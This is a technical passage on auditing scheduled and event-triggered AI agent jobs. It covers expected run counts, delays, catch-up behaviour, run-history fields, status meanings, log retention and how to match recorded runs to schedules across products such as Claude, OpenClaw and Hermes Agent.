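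If a task's GitHub connection is missing when a run is due, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours. It resumes automatically if the owner reconnects within that time; otherwise, it turns off. Suppose the connection expires at 8:00 on Monday 9 November and the task is due daily at 9:00. If the owner reconnects on Wednesday evening, Thursday's run is due as usual. If the owner reconnects on Friday, no run is due until the owner also switches the task back on.

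Gemini Enterprise's schedules depend on the user's credentials, which expire after 14 days unless the user refreshes them by hand. Google Cloud warns that scheduled agents will fail if the credentials expire. If a user last refreshed them at noon on Monday 2 November, a daily 9:00 job should work through Monday the 16th. The auditor should mark scheduled runs from Tuesday the 17th until the next refresh as expected failures. One refresh renews the schedules of all the user's agents, so a lapse is likely to stop them all at the same time.

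Other jobs end by design. Claude Code's recurring session tasks run one last time when they reach their seven-day limit. A Hermes job can have a repeat limit, such as five runs. The auditor has to count the runs to find when such a job ends, and can't rely on the schedule alone, because manual runs don't count towards the limit and a late run moves the end date.

### Deliberate delays and active hours

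Vendors delay some starts so that thousands of jobs don't begin at the same second. The auditor should therefore give each occurrence a latest expected start as well as its scheduled time.

| Scheduler | Difference from the scheduled time |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, every hour on the hour | Up to 5 minutes late, unless the job requires exact timing |
| Claude cloud task, exactly on the hour | Can be several minutes late |
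| Claude Desktop task | A few minutes late, by the same amount each time |
| Claude Code session task, recurring | Late by up to half the gap to the next run, and at most 30 minutes |
| Claude Code session task, one-time, at :00 or :30 | Up to 90 seconds early |
| Gemini Enterprise | Up to 5 minutes late |
| Hermes Agent | About a minute late, since it checks once a minute |
| ChatGPT, free plan | Anywhere in a window such as "morning" |

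A daily 9:00 job that starts at 9:25 is on time as a Claude Code session task but late as a Desktop task. Anthropic gives the example of a session task set for 7 and 37 minutes past each hour. These runs are 30 minutes apart, so the delay can be up to 15 minutes. If the delay is 14 minutes, the task runs at 21 and 51 minutes past. An evenly spaced schedule has the same delay every time, so a run that departs from its usual pattern deserves a closer look even if it is within the limit. Tasks that run every five minutes don't have this delay.

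OpenClaw can also limit a job to active hours. The window includes its start time but not its end time, and it can use a different time zone from the schedule. An hourly job with active hours of 08:00–22:00 is due 14 times a day, the last at 21:00. The web interface has a similar setting called "Between hours", which includes the last hour, so the same times give 15 runs a day. A recurring job skips any occurrence outside its active hours, while a one-time job waits for the window to open. If the start and end times are the same, the window is empty and the job never runs.

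For some OpenClaw jobs, the schedule sets only the earliest start time. A job with the `idleOnly` setting starts only when nothing else is running on that agent, including conversations and other jobs, so on a busy agent it may wait indefinitely. A job attached to a conversation also waits until that conversation is idle.

### Usage caps

When jobs share a usage cap, whether one job runs can depend on how much the others have used. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents that can schedule their own work. By default, the system allows 20 autonomous cycles (rounds of work by the agent) and 500,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) an hour. Once the agent reaches either limit, the scheduler skips jobs until the hour's window has moved on.

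Six jobs that each run every 15 minutes would need 24 cycles an hour, so under a limit of 20, at least four scheduled runs would not happen. The token limit can take effect sooner. If each cycle uses 50,000 tokens, the budget runs out after ten cycles. The auditor can tell from the schedule that some runs could not have taken place, but needs the token counts of the earlier runs to work out which ones.

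Claude's cloud tasks have hourly limits for each way of starting a run, and one-time runs count towards the same limit as other scheduled runs. Runs also use the owner's subscription allowance. Once that is used up, Anthropic rejects further runs until the allowance resets, unless the account has paid usage credits switched on. Heavy chat use in the afternoon could therefore stop an evening task from running.

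OpenClaw runs up to eight jobs at once, or up to 16 if enough memory is free, and usually postpones runs beyond that limit instead of cancelling them. According to OpenClaw, the scheduler retries a deferred timed job after 30 seconds, then doubles the wait each time, up to five minutes. Claude Desktop can skip a run because the previous run of the same task is still in progress or because other tasks are running. When a job's runs regularly last longer than the time between their scheduled starts, the auditor should expect fewer runs than the schedule implies.

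Failures also change how many runs to expect. After repeated errors, OpenClaw makes a recurring job wait longer before each new attempt, up to an hour, so a job meant to run every ten minutes may run only once an hour. Hermes can add runs by retrying a recurring job that couldn't reach the network before its first call to the model. It retries after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, but not beyond the job's next scheduled time. When a model provider reports that a usage limit won't reset for some hours, Hermes can hold the job until its first scheduled run after the reset, or in some cases make one attempt as soon as the limit resets.

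### Missed work

A scheduler on someone's own machine can't start anything while the machine is off. Suppose the machine is off from 8:00 on Thursday 5 November until 8:00 on Monday 9 November, so the mailbox job misses its Thursday and Friday occurrences. The table shows what to expect at 8:00 on Monday, before the ordinary run at 9:00.

| Scheduler | Extra runs to expect |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop task | One, for Friday's occurrence |
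| Claude Code session task | None |
| OpenClaw, default settings | Catch-up after a startup delay |
| OpenClaw, told to skip missed jobs | None |
| Hermes Agent, default settings | One, covering both days |
| Hermes Agent, catch-up switched off | None |

When the Desktop app starts or the computer wakes, Claude checks the last seven days for missed runs and starts one catch-up run for the most recent. It discards anything older, so a daily task that missed six days runs only once. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9:00 might run at 23:00 if the computer was asleep all day.

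OpenClaw catches up on missed runs of recurring jobs unless `cron.skipMissedJobs` is true. This setting doesn't affect catch-up for one-time jobs. At startup, OpenClaw reschedules overdue agent jobs instead of starting them all at once, so a catch-up run may begin some time after the restart. If a scheduled time passed while an earlier run of the same job was in progress, and that run succeeded, OpenClaw doesn't make up the missed run after a restart.

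Hermes first checks how late the run is. It allows a grace period of half the time between occurrences, but never less than 120 seconds or more than two hours:

grace = min(max(period ÷ 2, 120 seconds), 2 hours)

The grace period is half the time between runs, with a minimum of 120 seconds and a maximum of two hours. An hourly job therefore gets 30 minutes, a job that runs every three minutes gets 120 seconds, and a daily job gets two hours. If Hermes comes back at 10:30, it runs the 9:00 mailbox job and labels the run late. If it comes back at noon, the grace period is over, so it combines any missed runs into one and labels that run a catch-up.

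So by default, the job runs once in both cases. The grace period matters when the owner has switched catch-up off, because Hermes then skips the job at noon but still runs it at 10:30. A grace period that the owner sets for a particular job also acts as a cut-off, unless the owner has told that job always to catch up. But Hermes drops one-time reminders by default if they are more than 120 seconds late. In the hosted version, an outside service triggers the jobs, and Hermes by default gives that service ten minutes to try again before catching up itself.

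The main argument for catching up is that the work still gets done. According to OpenClaw, skipping avoids stale reminders and unnecessary model calls but means "dropping missed work". If the mailbox job summarises all unread messages, one run on Monday morning can cover Thursday and Friday as well, so the owner gets the same information, only later.

Running a missed job late can cause problems, because its prompt may have been written for a run that starts on time. If a job that summarises "today's messages" misses its Friday evening run and catches up on Monday, it will summarise Monday's messages. Combining missed runs into one makes this worse, because one run can't cover two separate days unless the prompt tells it to look back that far. A late run may also act at a bad time, for example by sending a customer a morning reminder at 23:00. After a long outage, many catch-up runs can come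 due at once, and Nous Research offers a setting to prevent that load after a planned stop.

Whether to catch up on missed runs or skip them depends on the prompt. Catching up suits a job that works through whatever has accumulated, and skipping suits one tied to a particular hour or day. A single setting for the whole installation will be wrong for some jobs, so Hermes's per-job setting is an advantage. Anthropic suggests putting the condition in the prompt, for instance by telling the agent to skip a review after 17:00 and report what it missed. The run is then still due, but it may correctly do almost nothing.

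### Jobs without a timetable

The four steps don't work for a job that starts after an outside event, since its settings contain a rule but no times. The auditor has to get the events from records kept at their source, such as the repository's list of pull requests, the mail provider's log or the records of the program that sent a web request. If the auditor used the scheduler's history instead, an event that never reached the scheduler would be missing from both the list of due runs and the list of actual runs.

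The next step is to apply the job's filters. For Claude's GitHub triggers, all the filter conditions must match, and a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) must match the whole field. The pattern `hotfix` therefore accepts only a pull request titled exactly "hotfix". Accepting any title that contains the word requires `.*hotfix.*`. If someone opened 12 pull requests with titles such as "hotfix for login", the first pattern gives no expected runs and the second gives 12.

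Even after filtering, the number of events may not equal the number of runs. Claude starts a separate session for each GitHub event but drops events above an hourly cap. ChatGPT may group several events together, and it allows 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks. Because 720 is 24 times 30, runs that stay within the hourly cap will normally stay within the daily cap too.

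OpenClaw's stream jobs can combine many events into one run. If new lines arrive while a run is in progress, or within 30 seconds of the last run starting, OpenClaw puts them into one waiting batch. Forty error lines over 20 seconds would probably lead to two runs, one for the first line and one for the rest. The auditor should check that each event was in some batch, without expecting a separate run for each.

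For a condition watcher, the schedule gives only the times of the checks, 2,880 a day if they run every 30 seconds. To work out when the agent should have started, the auditor also needs the history of whatever the script was watching. For a watcher on a software build, that is the build system's record of when the status changed.

An OpenClaw agent can propose the time of its own next check. OpenClaw measures the wait from the end of a successful run and silently moves any proposal outside the job's limits to the nearest limit. If the limits are 15 minutes and four hours and each run lasts five minutes, an agent that makes a proposal every time can run from about 6 to 72 times a day. If the agent makes no proposal, the normal schedule applies. If a run fails, OpenClaw discards any new proposal from that run.

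The auditor can narrow this range with the transcripts. Each one should contain the call that proposed the next check, so the auditor can calculate the next due time by adding the proposed wait to the time that run ended and applying the limits. The same method works for Claude Code's self-paced loops, because Claude prints the chosen delay and its reason at the end of each round. The delay is between one minute and one hour. If Claude ends a round without choosing a delay or stopping the loop, Claude Code schedules one more wake-up about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if Claude doesn't choose a delay in that round either.

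This reconstruction depends on an unbroken series of transcripts. If one is missing, the auditor knows only the earliest and latest times for the next run, and the uncertainty carries forward until the next surviving transcript. A three-hour gap in a job with a four-hour maximum is not evidence of a missed run. In a Claude Code loop, the same gap is evidence of one unless the loop had stopped or its session was closed or busy.

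## What a run history proves

Once the auditor knows which runs were due, they can check the scheduler's run history to see which ones took place. A row is good evidence that the scheduler started a run at about the stated time, but weaker evidence of what the run achieved. A missing row proves little by itself, because several ordinary events leave no row and some schedulers delete old rows within days. Unless otherwise dated, the details below come from documentation as of early December 2026.

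### The fields of a run record

Products keep different selections of these fields.

| Field | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job identity | Which stored job the run belonged to | What the job's prompt and settings were at the time |
| Run identity | That two records describe the same run | Whether the run repeated an earlier attempt |
| Due time | Which occurrence the scheduler assigned to the run | Whether the schedule was the one the owner wanted |
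| Start and end | When the scheduler began the run and recorded its end | When each action took place, and whether anything continued afterwards |
| Trigger | Whether a schedule, an event or a request started the run | Who was behind a web request |
| Outcome | How the run ended, in that product's terms | Whether the run did what the prompt asked |
| Delivery | Whether the result reached its channel | Whether anyone read it |
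| Transcript link | Which conversation to read | Whether the conversation still exists and covers only this run |

The safest way to refer to a run is by its own identifier. In OpenClaw, a link that contains the identifier opens that exact run. If a link has only a start time or a shared session, and more than one run matches, OpenClaw opens none of them.

In Hermes Agent, the record of a scheduled run includes the time it was due, in a field called `scheduled_instant`, according to Nous Research. An auditor can therefore tell which occurrence a late run belongs to. A run that someone starts from the dashboard before the job is due has no such value. Hermes also doesn't count a run towards an occurrence if the run finished before the occurrence was due. The same check is useful for other products, if it allows for tasks that can start early, such as Claude Code's one-time session tasks.

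OpenClaw's history can also show how long a run took and how many tokens it used, although older rows may lack some of these figures. The figures help an auditor decide which runs to read first. If the mailbox summary normally takes four minutes and 60,000 tokens, a run recorded as successful after five seconds and 900 tokens probably didn't read much mail. Work may continue after the recorded end time, because an OpenClaw script can start a background command that keeps running after the script's job has ended.

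A record of the trigger rarely identifies a person. A Claude cloud task can have a schedule, a web address and a GitHub trigger at once, and anyone with the token for the web address can start it. Hermes marks starts that were late or made up for missed work, but the field it uses, `last_dispatch`, covers only the latest start.

For delivery, OpenClaw stores a status, the channel and the recipient, plus message identifiers if the chat service confirmed the message and returned them. The identifiers are the best evidence, since the auditor can use them to look the message up in the chat service. These fields cover only messages the scheduler sent. Messages the model sent itself, using a tool, appear in the transcript. An agent with nothing to report can deliberately send no message by answering `NO_REPLY`, and OpenClaw then stores a reason why none was sent.

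The transcript link can open a conversation that contains more than one run. OpenClaw starts a new conversation for each isolated run, but a job with a custom session adds every run to the same conversation. The auditor then needs the start and end times to tell the runs apart.

### What "success" means

On the page of a Claude cloud task, the row for a finished run ends with "Error" or "Cancelled" unless the run counts as successful. Anthropic counts a run as successful when its session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Blocked network requests, missing tools and work that Claude couldn't complete appear only in the transcript. "Failed" also includes runs whose session someone archived before the run started.

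The owner can ask Claude Code why a task did nothing during a run. Claude then reads that run's log and reports any tool errors or refused permissions. That answer comes from a model, so an auditor should use it to find the relevant log lines and treat those lines as the evidence.

According to its *v2026.8.1* release notes, OpenClaw records two outcomes for each run. The `status` field records whether the payload ran, and can be `ok`, `error` or `skipped`. The `completionStatus` field records whether the whole run completed, including any delivery the job requires, and can be `succeeded`, `failed` or `unknown`.

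Hermes puts both facts into a single status with five values:

- `ok`: the agent's run succeeded, and so did any delivery.
- `delivery_queued`: the run succeeded, and its message is waiting to go out.
- `delivery_failed`: the run succeeded, but its output never reached the recipient.
- `error`: the agent's run failed.
- `blocked_config`: a check before the start prevented the run.

Even `ok` doesn't prove that the owner received anything. The job may have no recipient, or the agent may have suppressed its own report by beginning it with `[SILENT]`.

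Suppose that on Monday the agent reads the mailbox and writes a good summary, but the chat service rejects the message because the owner has deleted the channel. The same run would look like this:

| Record | Result shown for Monday |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, `status` | `ok` |
| OpenClaw, `completionStatus` | `failed` |
| OpenClaw, web interface | OK · Error |
| Hermes Agent | `delivery_failed` |
| Claude cloud task that posts to the chat service itself | Succeeded |

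If the owner had set OpenClaw's delivery to "best effort", OpenClaw would not count the rejected message as a failure either. None of the five results would change if the run had also deleted 40 messages.

The products also use different labels when they can't confirm that a message was delivered. If the Hermes process dies while sending, Hermes records `delivery_failed` with a note that the outcome is unknown and that it did not try again. OpenClaw records `unknown` when a chat service accepts a message without returning an identifier, and it also does not resend the message. In either case the owner may have received the message, so the auditor should check the chat before reporting a failed delivery.

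These definitions affect how an auditor searches. The status filter in OpenClaw's web interface uses the execution status, so filtering for errors leaves out Monday's run. Searching for the text of the delivery error finds it. OpenClaw also switches off a recurring job after ten consecutive execution failures, but delivery failures don't count, so a job whose messages never arrive can keep running for months with `ok` on every row.

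A run marked "failed" may still have done its work. If a one-time OpenClaw job did its work but could not deliver the result, enabling the job again repeats the work instead of resending the result. A job that pays an invoice or deletes mail would then do so twice. An auditor who finds two runs close together should check the delivery result of the earlier one.

A job's status can differ from the status of its runs. According to Microsoft's *Create and Edit Scheduled Tasks*, a task in Azure SRE Agent changes to "Failed" after three consecutive failures. A task that fails every other run would therefore stay "On". The auditor can count its failures in the execution threads. Each run has its own thread, which includes the agent's planning steps, its tool calls with their timing, and a summary of the outcome.

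### Events that leave no row

Some occurrences add nothing to OpenClaw's run history, even though the scheduler worked as designed. According to OpenClaw, a recurring job that comes due outside its active hours shows "Skipped" as its last result but gets no row in the history. A condition check that finds nothing adds no row either. OpenClaw keeps counts of checks and matches with the job, so the auditor can see that checks ran, but not what happened at each one. For stream jobs, `streamDroppedBatches` counts batches that never started a run, and `streamCoalescedBatches` counts batches that OpenClaw merged.

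The same events do leave a row when a person starts them. If the owner presses "Run now" outside the active hours, the history shows the attempt. If the owner manually runs a watcher whose condition isn't met, the history shows a skipped run with the reason "trigger condition not met". An auditor who sees a few such rows could wrongly assume that OpenClaw records every skip.

Claude Desktop's history lists skipped runs and, according to Anthropic, shows whether each was skipped because the computer was asleep or because another run prevented it. Local tasks also don't run while the app is closed, but Anthropic doesn't include this among the reasons, so an auditor shouldn't count on finding an entry for every day the app was closed.

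Hermes falls between the two. Nous Research requires every occurrence of a recurring job to have either a row in the run table or a logged skip with a reason. An export of the run table alone may therefore omit the explanation for a gap.

If Thursday's row is missing on OpenClaw, the job may have been outside its active hours or switched off, or the machine may have been down. The job may also have run and its row expired. The gap looks the same in every case, but the consequences for the owner are very different. On Claude Desktop, an entry marked "skipped" with a reason shows that the job didn't run that day and why.

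The auditor should also rule out the simpler possibility that the row exists but the screen doesn't show it. OpenClaw's interface now reports an empty history only after a successful request has found no runs for the chosen filters. The release notes for version 2026.8.1 list a fix for a scheduler page that looked empty while it was still loading, so a screenshot of an empty page from an earlier version is poor evidence.

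OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a filter that can mislead in a similar way. According to OpenAI, the app automatically archives runs with nothing to report, and its Triage inbox shows the runs with findings. The auditor has to set the inbox to show all runs before counting them.

### How records change and disappear

Archiving a successful session of a Claude cloud task changes the run's result from "Succeeded" to "Cancelled". If the mailbox's owner archives the week's four sessions on Saturday, an auditor who reads the history on Monday will see four cancelled runs and could easily conclude that someone had stopped them. "Cancelled" means only that the run didn't fail and that its session is now in the archive. The end of the transcript shows whether the agent finished.

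Some changes are automatic. Hermes replaces `delivery_queued` with a final result once the outcome of the delivery is known, so two exports made a few minutes apart can differ even if nobody edited anything. In OpenClaw, a successful second attempt at delivery clears the earlier error. Every export should therefore include the time the auditor made it. A few `delivery_queued` entries in Hermes never change. If a job that uses no agent passes its output to a Bot Chat, the built-in chat of an agent profile on the same machine, the status stays at `delivery_queued` even after that chat has processed the output.

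OpenClaw keeps the rows of finished runs for seven days. It also keeps no more than the newest 2,000 rows for each job and history class (a category of history record), and whichever limit comes first applies. For a job that adds one row per run, the time until the ceiling is simple to work out:

- Every five minutes: 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 minutes, or 6 days, 22 hours and 40 minutes.
- Every minute: 2,000 × 1 = 2,000 minutes, or 33 hours and 20 minutes.

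Seven days contain 10,080 minutes, so the five-minute job reaches the ceiling 80 minutes before its oldest row would have expired. The one-minute job loses most of the week's rows. If an auditor looks at its history on Friday at 18:00, the oldest row will be from Thursday at about 8:40. The ceiling applies to each job separately, so a busy job doesn't push out a quiet job's rows.

For the daily mailbox job, only the seven-day limit matters. The row for a run that finished at 9:04 on Monday 2 November disappears at about 9:04 on Monday 9 November. An auditor who starts work at 10:00 that day will find one run fewer than the owner saw earlier that morning.

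Rows that OpenClaw classes as lost remain for only 24 hours. By default, the sessions of isolated runs also expire after 24 hours, so a row may remain for most of the week without the transcript it links to. Turning off the scheduler does not stop this clean-up. The owner can stop it for sessions by setting `cron.sessionRetention` to `false`, which is worth doing as soon as somebody suspects a problem.

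### What enterprise logs record about scheduled runs

Companies that use these products can often export central audit logs, but these may not fill the gaps. At present, the logs are better evidence that an account used an AI product than that a schedule started the run.

Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for retrieving an organisation's records, has a feed of activities and a separate set of session transcripts. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* listed 645 types of activity. They include creating and deleting a Claude Code session and changing the schedule of a recurring security scan, but none covers creating, editing or starting a scheduled task. Recording begins only when the organisation switches on the API, and Anthropic does not fill in earlier activity.

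Whether an auditor can get a run's transcript through the API depends partly on where the run took place. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the API returns the transcript of a cloud run of a scheduled task in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. It includes an identifier for the agent and the name of a user, but not the task's name or schedule. The API does not return cloud runs of Claude Code tasks, and it cannot list either kind of task. For Claude Code cloud tasks, the auditor therefore needs the owner's help to open each run from the owner's account. This was still true in early December 2026.

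The API covers Claude Code sessions in the Desktop app, so the local sessions it returns should include runs of Claude Desktop's local tasks. But Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* shows no status or schedule in those records. Anthropic stores a local session as a series of calls to the model and deletes each call when its retention period ends. The recorded start is the time of the oldest remaining call, so it can move later. A session that began at 9:00 may appear to have begun at 9:02 once its first three calls have expired.

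Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, has better coverage. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* describes an Audit page that shows which routines are scheduled. The agent also acts under its own service accounts, so its actions are distinguishable from staff actions in the logs of connected tools. The product was still in public beta.

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes two kinds of access for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. The first is a set of logs that nobody can edit, available for 30 days, which includes changes to a workspace's Codex policies. The second returns an item's state at the time of the request, so it can't show what a setting was last month. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI removed an older way to export conversations. If a company's archive of conversations stops on that date, an out-of-date export tool is a likely reason.

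The help page does not mention scheduled runs. *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, documentation from the data-transfer company Fivetran, lists the log tables that Fivetran copies. These include tables for conversations, Codex, custom agents and administrators' actions, but none for schedules. Enkrypt AI, a security company, says that the logs for custom agents include the messages from the agents' runs and the instructions people gave them. A scheduled run may therefore leave messages in these logs. As of early December 2026, however, none of this documentation describes a field that links the messages to a schedule or a due time.

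Microsoft documents Copilot log fields for the user, the agent and its version, the application, the files the agent opened and the message identifiers. A copy of the documentation from November 2025 lists no field for a trigger, a schedule or a due time, so an entry for a prompt that ran on a timer might look as if the user had typed it. The logs also omit the text of the messages. Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default.

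Administrators can list their users' scheduled Copilot prompts with scripts from Microsoft's *Inventory for scheduled prompts*. The list matters most after an organisation turns the feature off. According to Microsoft, users can then no longer see or manage their scheduled prompts, but the prompts keep running until their schedules end. Prompts from the public preview run in Power Automate instead and don't appear on the Copilot page.

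In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the number of log entries is not a reliable count of runs. Microsoft warns that one action can produce several logged events and that some channels are not logged. Ten entries could come from fewer than ten runs, and an agent could run often on an unlogged channel and have no entries.

A log may also omit events it is documented to record. Datadog Security Labs changed an agent in Copilot Studio and compared the log with Microsoft's list of recorded actions. After 24 hours, the log still had no entries for changes to the agent's authentication, publication, sharing or analytics settings. Microsoft has since fixed the problem. Before treating a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened, an auditor can easily run a similar test by creating a harmless scheduled task, letting it run, and seeing which entries appear.

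### The order of collection

Since the records expire at such different rates, the auditor should export the shortest-lived ones first.

| When the record can disappear | What to collect |
|---|---|
| At the next run | The latest status and start type in Hermes, the last result of an OpenClaw job, and warnings in Claude that begin "The last run" |
| After 24 hours | OpenClaw's isolated sessions and lost rows |
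| After seven days, or sooner for frequent jobs | OpenClaw's run history |
| After 30 days | OpenAI's compliance logs |
| After 180 days, by default | Microsoft's Copilot logs |
| After six years | Anthropic's activity feed |

Claude's and Cowork's cloud sessions don't fit into this order because their owner can delete them at any time, and Anthropic can't recover deleted Cowork sessions. The auditor should save both kinds on the first day and ask the owner not to archive or delete anything in the meantime. Local Claude sessions normally last six years, but Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* gives only 30 days for organisations that use its settings for health data. A company can also set its own period. Shortening it makes older messages unavailable immediately, and lengthening it again does not bring back those that have expired.

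If the auditor copied OpenClaw's data directory at the start of the audit, that copy already contains the run history rows and sessions. If the auditor has to export the history job by job, the most frequent job should come first, since a job that runs every minute and has reached its row limit loses 60 rows for every hour of delay. The export also has to include enough rows, because the 50 in OpenClaw's own example of the history command cover just over four hours of a job that runs every five minutes.

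By default, Anthropic's exports cut each tool input and each text result to 10,000 bytes, so the auditor should request the larger limit of about 1 MiB. New sessions can take some minutes to appear, so an auditor who exports in stages should overlap each period with the one before and remove the duplicates. The lists don't include a total, so Anthropic advises recording where each export began and ended and how many records it returned.

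## Matching runs to schedules and explaining the differences

For each job, the auditor now has a list of the occurrences that were due and a list of the runs the scheduler recorded. The auditor matches each occurrence to its run. An occurrence with no matching run was missed, and any leftover run needs another explanation, such as somebody pressing "Run now".

### Pairing runs with occurrences

The matching has five steps:

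1. If a run's record includes a due time, pair the run with that occurrence.
2. Set aside the runs that the history labels as manual.
3. For each remaining run, list the unfilled occurrences that fall within the matching window, which is the longest delay after an occurrence within which a run may still count as belonging to it.
4. Give each run at most one occurrence, and each occurrence at most one run. Choose the arrangement with the most pairs and, if several have the same number, the one with the smallest total delay.
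5. Classify whatever is left over.

If a scheduler can start a job early, as Claude Code can with one-time tasks, the window also has to open slightly before the due time.

Suppose an hourly job was due at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and the history has unlabelled runs at 9:02, 10:20, 11:03 and 11:30. With a window of 50 minutes, the 9:02, 10:20 and 11:03 runs match the three scheduled times, for a total delay of 25 minutes. Matching the 11:30 run to 11:00 would raise the total to 52 minutes, so the 11:30 run stays unmatched. Step 4 maximizes the number of pairs before minimizing the total delay, because matching no runs would give a total delay of zero.

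Pairing as many runs with scheduled times as possible favours harmless explanations. If the 10:00 run never started and the owner ran the job by hand at 10:20, a history that doesn't label manual runs would lead the algorithm to classify the manual run as a late scheduled run. An auditor should therefore treat a late match as provisional until some record explains the delay.

A recorded due time avoids the problem. IBM's scheduler lists the scheduled time and executed time of each attempt side by side. It shows both in the time zone of the viewer's browser, so someone in California sees 3:00 for a job due at 6:00 in New York. The auditor has to convert these times before comparing them with a list in UTC.

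### Why start times are not enough

If the matching window is shorter than the shortest gap between occurrences, a run can belong to only one of them. Once the window is as long as that gap, some runs can belong to more than one. With an hourly job and a 60-minute window, a run that starts at exactly 10:00 could be the 10:00 run on time or the 9:00 run an hour late. With a 90-minute window, every run that starts in the first half of an hour has two possible occurrences.

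Suppose an hourly job's history shows runs at 8:00 and 10:05 and none in between. The machine may have been asleep at 9:00, and the 10:00 run may have started five minutes late. Or the 9:00 run may have waited in a queue until 10:05, with the scheduler dropping the 10:00 run because the job was still busy. Both cases produce the same start times. The algorithm matches the 10:05 run to the 10:00 slot because that implies a delay of 5 minutes instead of 65. If the queue was the real cause, the auditor will look for the missed run in the 9:00 logs instead of the 10:00 logs.

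Sometimes the total delay doesn't favour either pairing. If runs start at 10:05 and 10:10, and the 9:00 and 10:00 occurrences are both unfilled, pairing them in order gives delays of 65 and 10 minutes. Swapping them gives 70 and 5. Both add up to 75, and this is no coincidence:

total delay = sum of start times − sum of due times

Changing which run is paired with which scheduled occurrence changes neither sum. Pairing them in order is a sensible convention, but it doesn't show which run belonged to which occurrence.

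The window should therefore be long enough to allow for the scheduler's ordinary delays but shorter than the shortest gap between scheduled runs. With `*/35` in the minute field, the gaps alternate between 35 and 25 minutes, so the window has to be under 25 minutes. Catch-up runs need separate treatment because one run may cover many hours of missed work. The auditor can identify them by the scheduler's label or, if there is none, by a start time soon after the machine or the scheduler came back up.

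### How Hermes Agent makes the match exact

Hermes Agent keeps a ledger, a database of attempted runs, that records when each scheduled attempt was due and when the scheduler claimed it. Nous Research requires a row or a logged skip for every occurrence of a recurring job, so the auditor can match runs to the schedule by due time and doesn't need a time window.

Take an hourly job that is due at 9:00. The scheduler goes through these steps:

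1. It finds during its check, once a minute, that the job is due.
2. It moves the job's next due time to 10:00. In the same save, it adds a note called `pending_slot` with the 9:00 due time and the process handling it.
3. It claims the occurrence, records the attempt in the ledger as `claimed`, and clears the note.
4. It starts the run, and the row changes to `running` and then to a final state such as `completed`, `failed` or `unknown`.

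Moving the due time before the run starts prevents a job that crashes the scheduler from starting again after every restart. But if the crash comes before the claim, the 9:00 occurrence could be lost. If a later check finds the note and can establish that the process is gone, it makes 9:00 due again and logs a warning. It does this only once for each lost occurrence, and the usual grace and catch-up rules then apply.

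If the crash comes after the claim but before the run starts, the row stays at `claimed` until Hermes establishes that the process has died, and then changes to `unknown`. By default, a process that is alive but silent loses its claim after two hours. Hermes doesn't automatically rerun an unknown attempt, because it assumes a run may have changed something once it has been claimed. The auditor should count unknown occurrences separately, since the ledger accounts for them but doesn't show that the work took place.

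In Nous Research's description, skipped occurrences share a row. If three occurrences pass during an outage and one catch-up run covers them, there is one row for the run and another marked `missed ×2`. With catch-up switched off, there would be a single row marked `missed ×3`, with the reason. Counting rows therefore doesn't give the number of runs or the number of missed occurrences.

Runs can be matched exactly only where the ledger is complete. Hermes prunes old finished rows, and rows from older versions may have no due time. Restoring the ledger from a backup removes everything recorded since the backup. The job's record includes a count of completed runs, so a count well above the number of surviving rows suggests that some rows are missing. If the disk is full, Hermes doesn't start jobs whose runs it can't record. The auditor will then find a gap followed by a catch-up run, but the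 job didn't cause the gap.

Colliery's *Guaranteed Execution Architecture* describes a similar design for a pipeline scheduler. It also stores the due time and the claim time, and a claimed row that still has no linked execution after a set period indicates a lost run. But the table is defined so that deleting a schedule also deletes its rows, which removes the evidence of lost runs if someone deletes the schedule before the audit.

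### The eight results

After matching, the auditor gives each occurrence and each leftover run one of these labels.

| Result | Meaning | Likely causes | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | The run started by its latest expected start | Normal operation | Due time and start time |
| Late | The run started after that, but within the matching window | A busy queue, a retry, a computer waking up | The job's waiting state, or a failed row just before |
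| Catch-up | The run made up for one or more missed occurrences | A restart or the end of a pause | The scheduler's label and the restart time |
| Missed, with a reason | No run started, and a record explains why | A skip setting or an overlap with the previous run | The skip row or log line |
| Missed, without a reason | No run started, and no record explains why | A stopped machine, a stuck scheduler or an expired row | The system's boot log and the histories of other jobs |
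| Duplicate | An occurrence has more than one run | A retry, a restored backup or a second installation | Two rows with the same due time |
| Manual | Someone started a known job outside its schedule | A test or a wish for an early result | The trigger field or the conversation with the request |
| Unscheduled | No occurrence, event or request explains the run | A forgotten job, another timer or an intruder | Creation records and the operating system's schedules |

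Strictly, manual runs are unscheduled too. The audit counts them separately because their cause is known.

While an OpenClaw job waits for a free slot, its state includes the reason for the wait, when it began and the number of attempts. According to OpenClaw, completing the run clears this information. Each retry also replaces the previous one in the record, so the history doesn't contain a skipped row for each attempt. To find out why a job is often late, someone has to check its state while it is waiting.

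### Finding the cause of a missed run

The quickest test for an unexplained gap is to check whether other jobs have a gap at the same time. If they all do, the machine or the scheduler was probably down, and the system's boot log should show which. If only one job stopped, the cause is more likely that job's settings or state.

In spring 2026, varunt, a user of the coding tool Cursor, reported a case of this kind in *Cursor automations stopped running on hourly schedule*. An hourly job had last run successfully on 20 March, but the user's daily jobs still worked, and so did manual runs of the hourly one. Cursor explained that the timer was still starting the job every hour, but an earlier run had got stuck. The system still listed that run as active, so a rule against overlapping runs blocked every new one. Manual runs bypassed the rule.

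A successful manual run is therefore weak evidence that a schedule works. The hosted version of Hermes can show the same pattern when the outside service that triggers the jobs can't reach the agent. The job's `last_fire_error` field then contains the time and the reason, but the ledger has no row. The next successful run clears the field, so pressing "Run now" to test the job may destroy the only evidence of the fault.

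When jobs stop, OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting* recommends checking whether someone has disabled the scheduler, in the settings or through an environment variable, and whether the Gateway has been running continuously. It also lists a mismatch between the schedule's time zone and the host's. In that case the jobs ran at other hours, and the auditor will see equal numbers of missed and unexplained runs, with each unexplained run offset from a missed one by the same amount. A history entry with the reason `not-due` means that someone asked OpenClaw to run the job only if it was due, and it wasn't, so it isn't a missed run.

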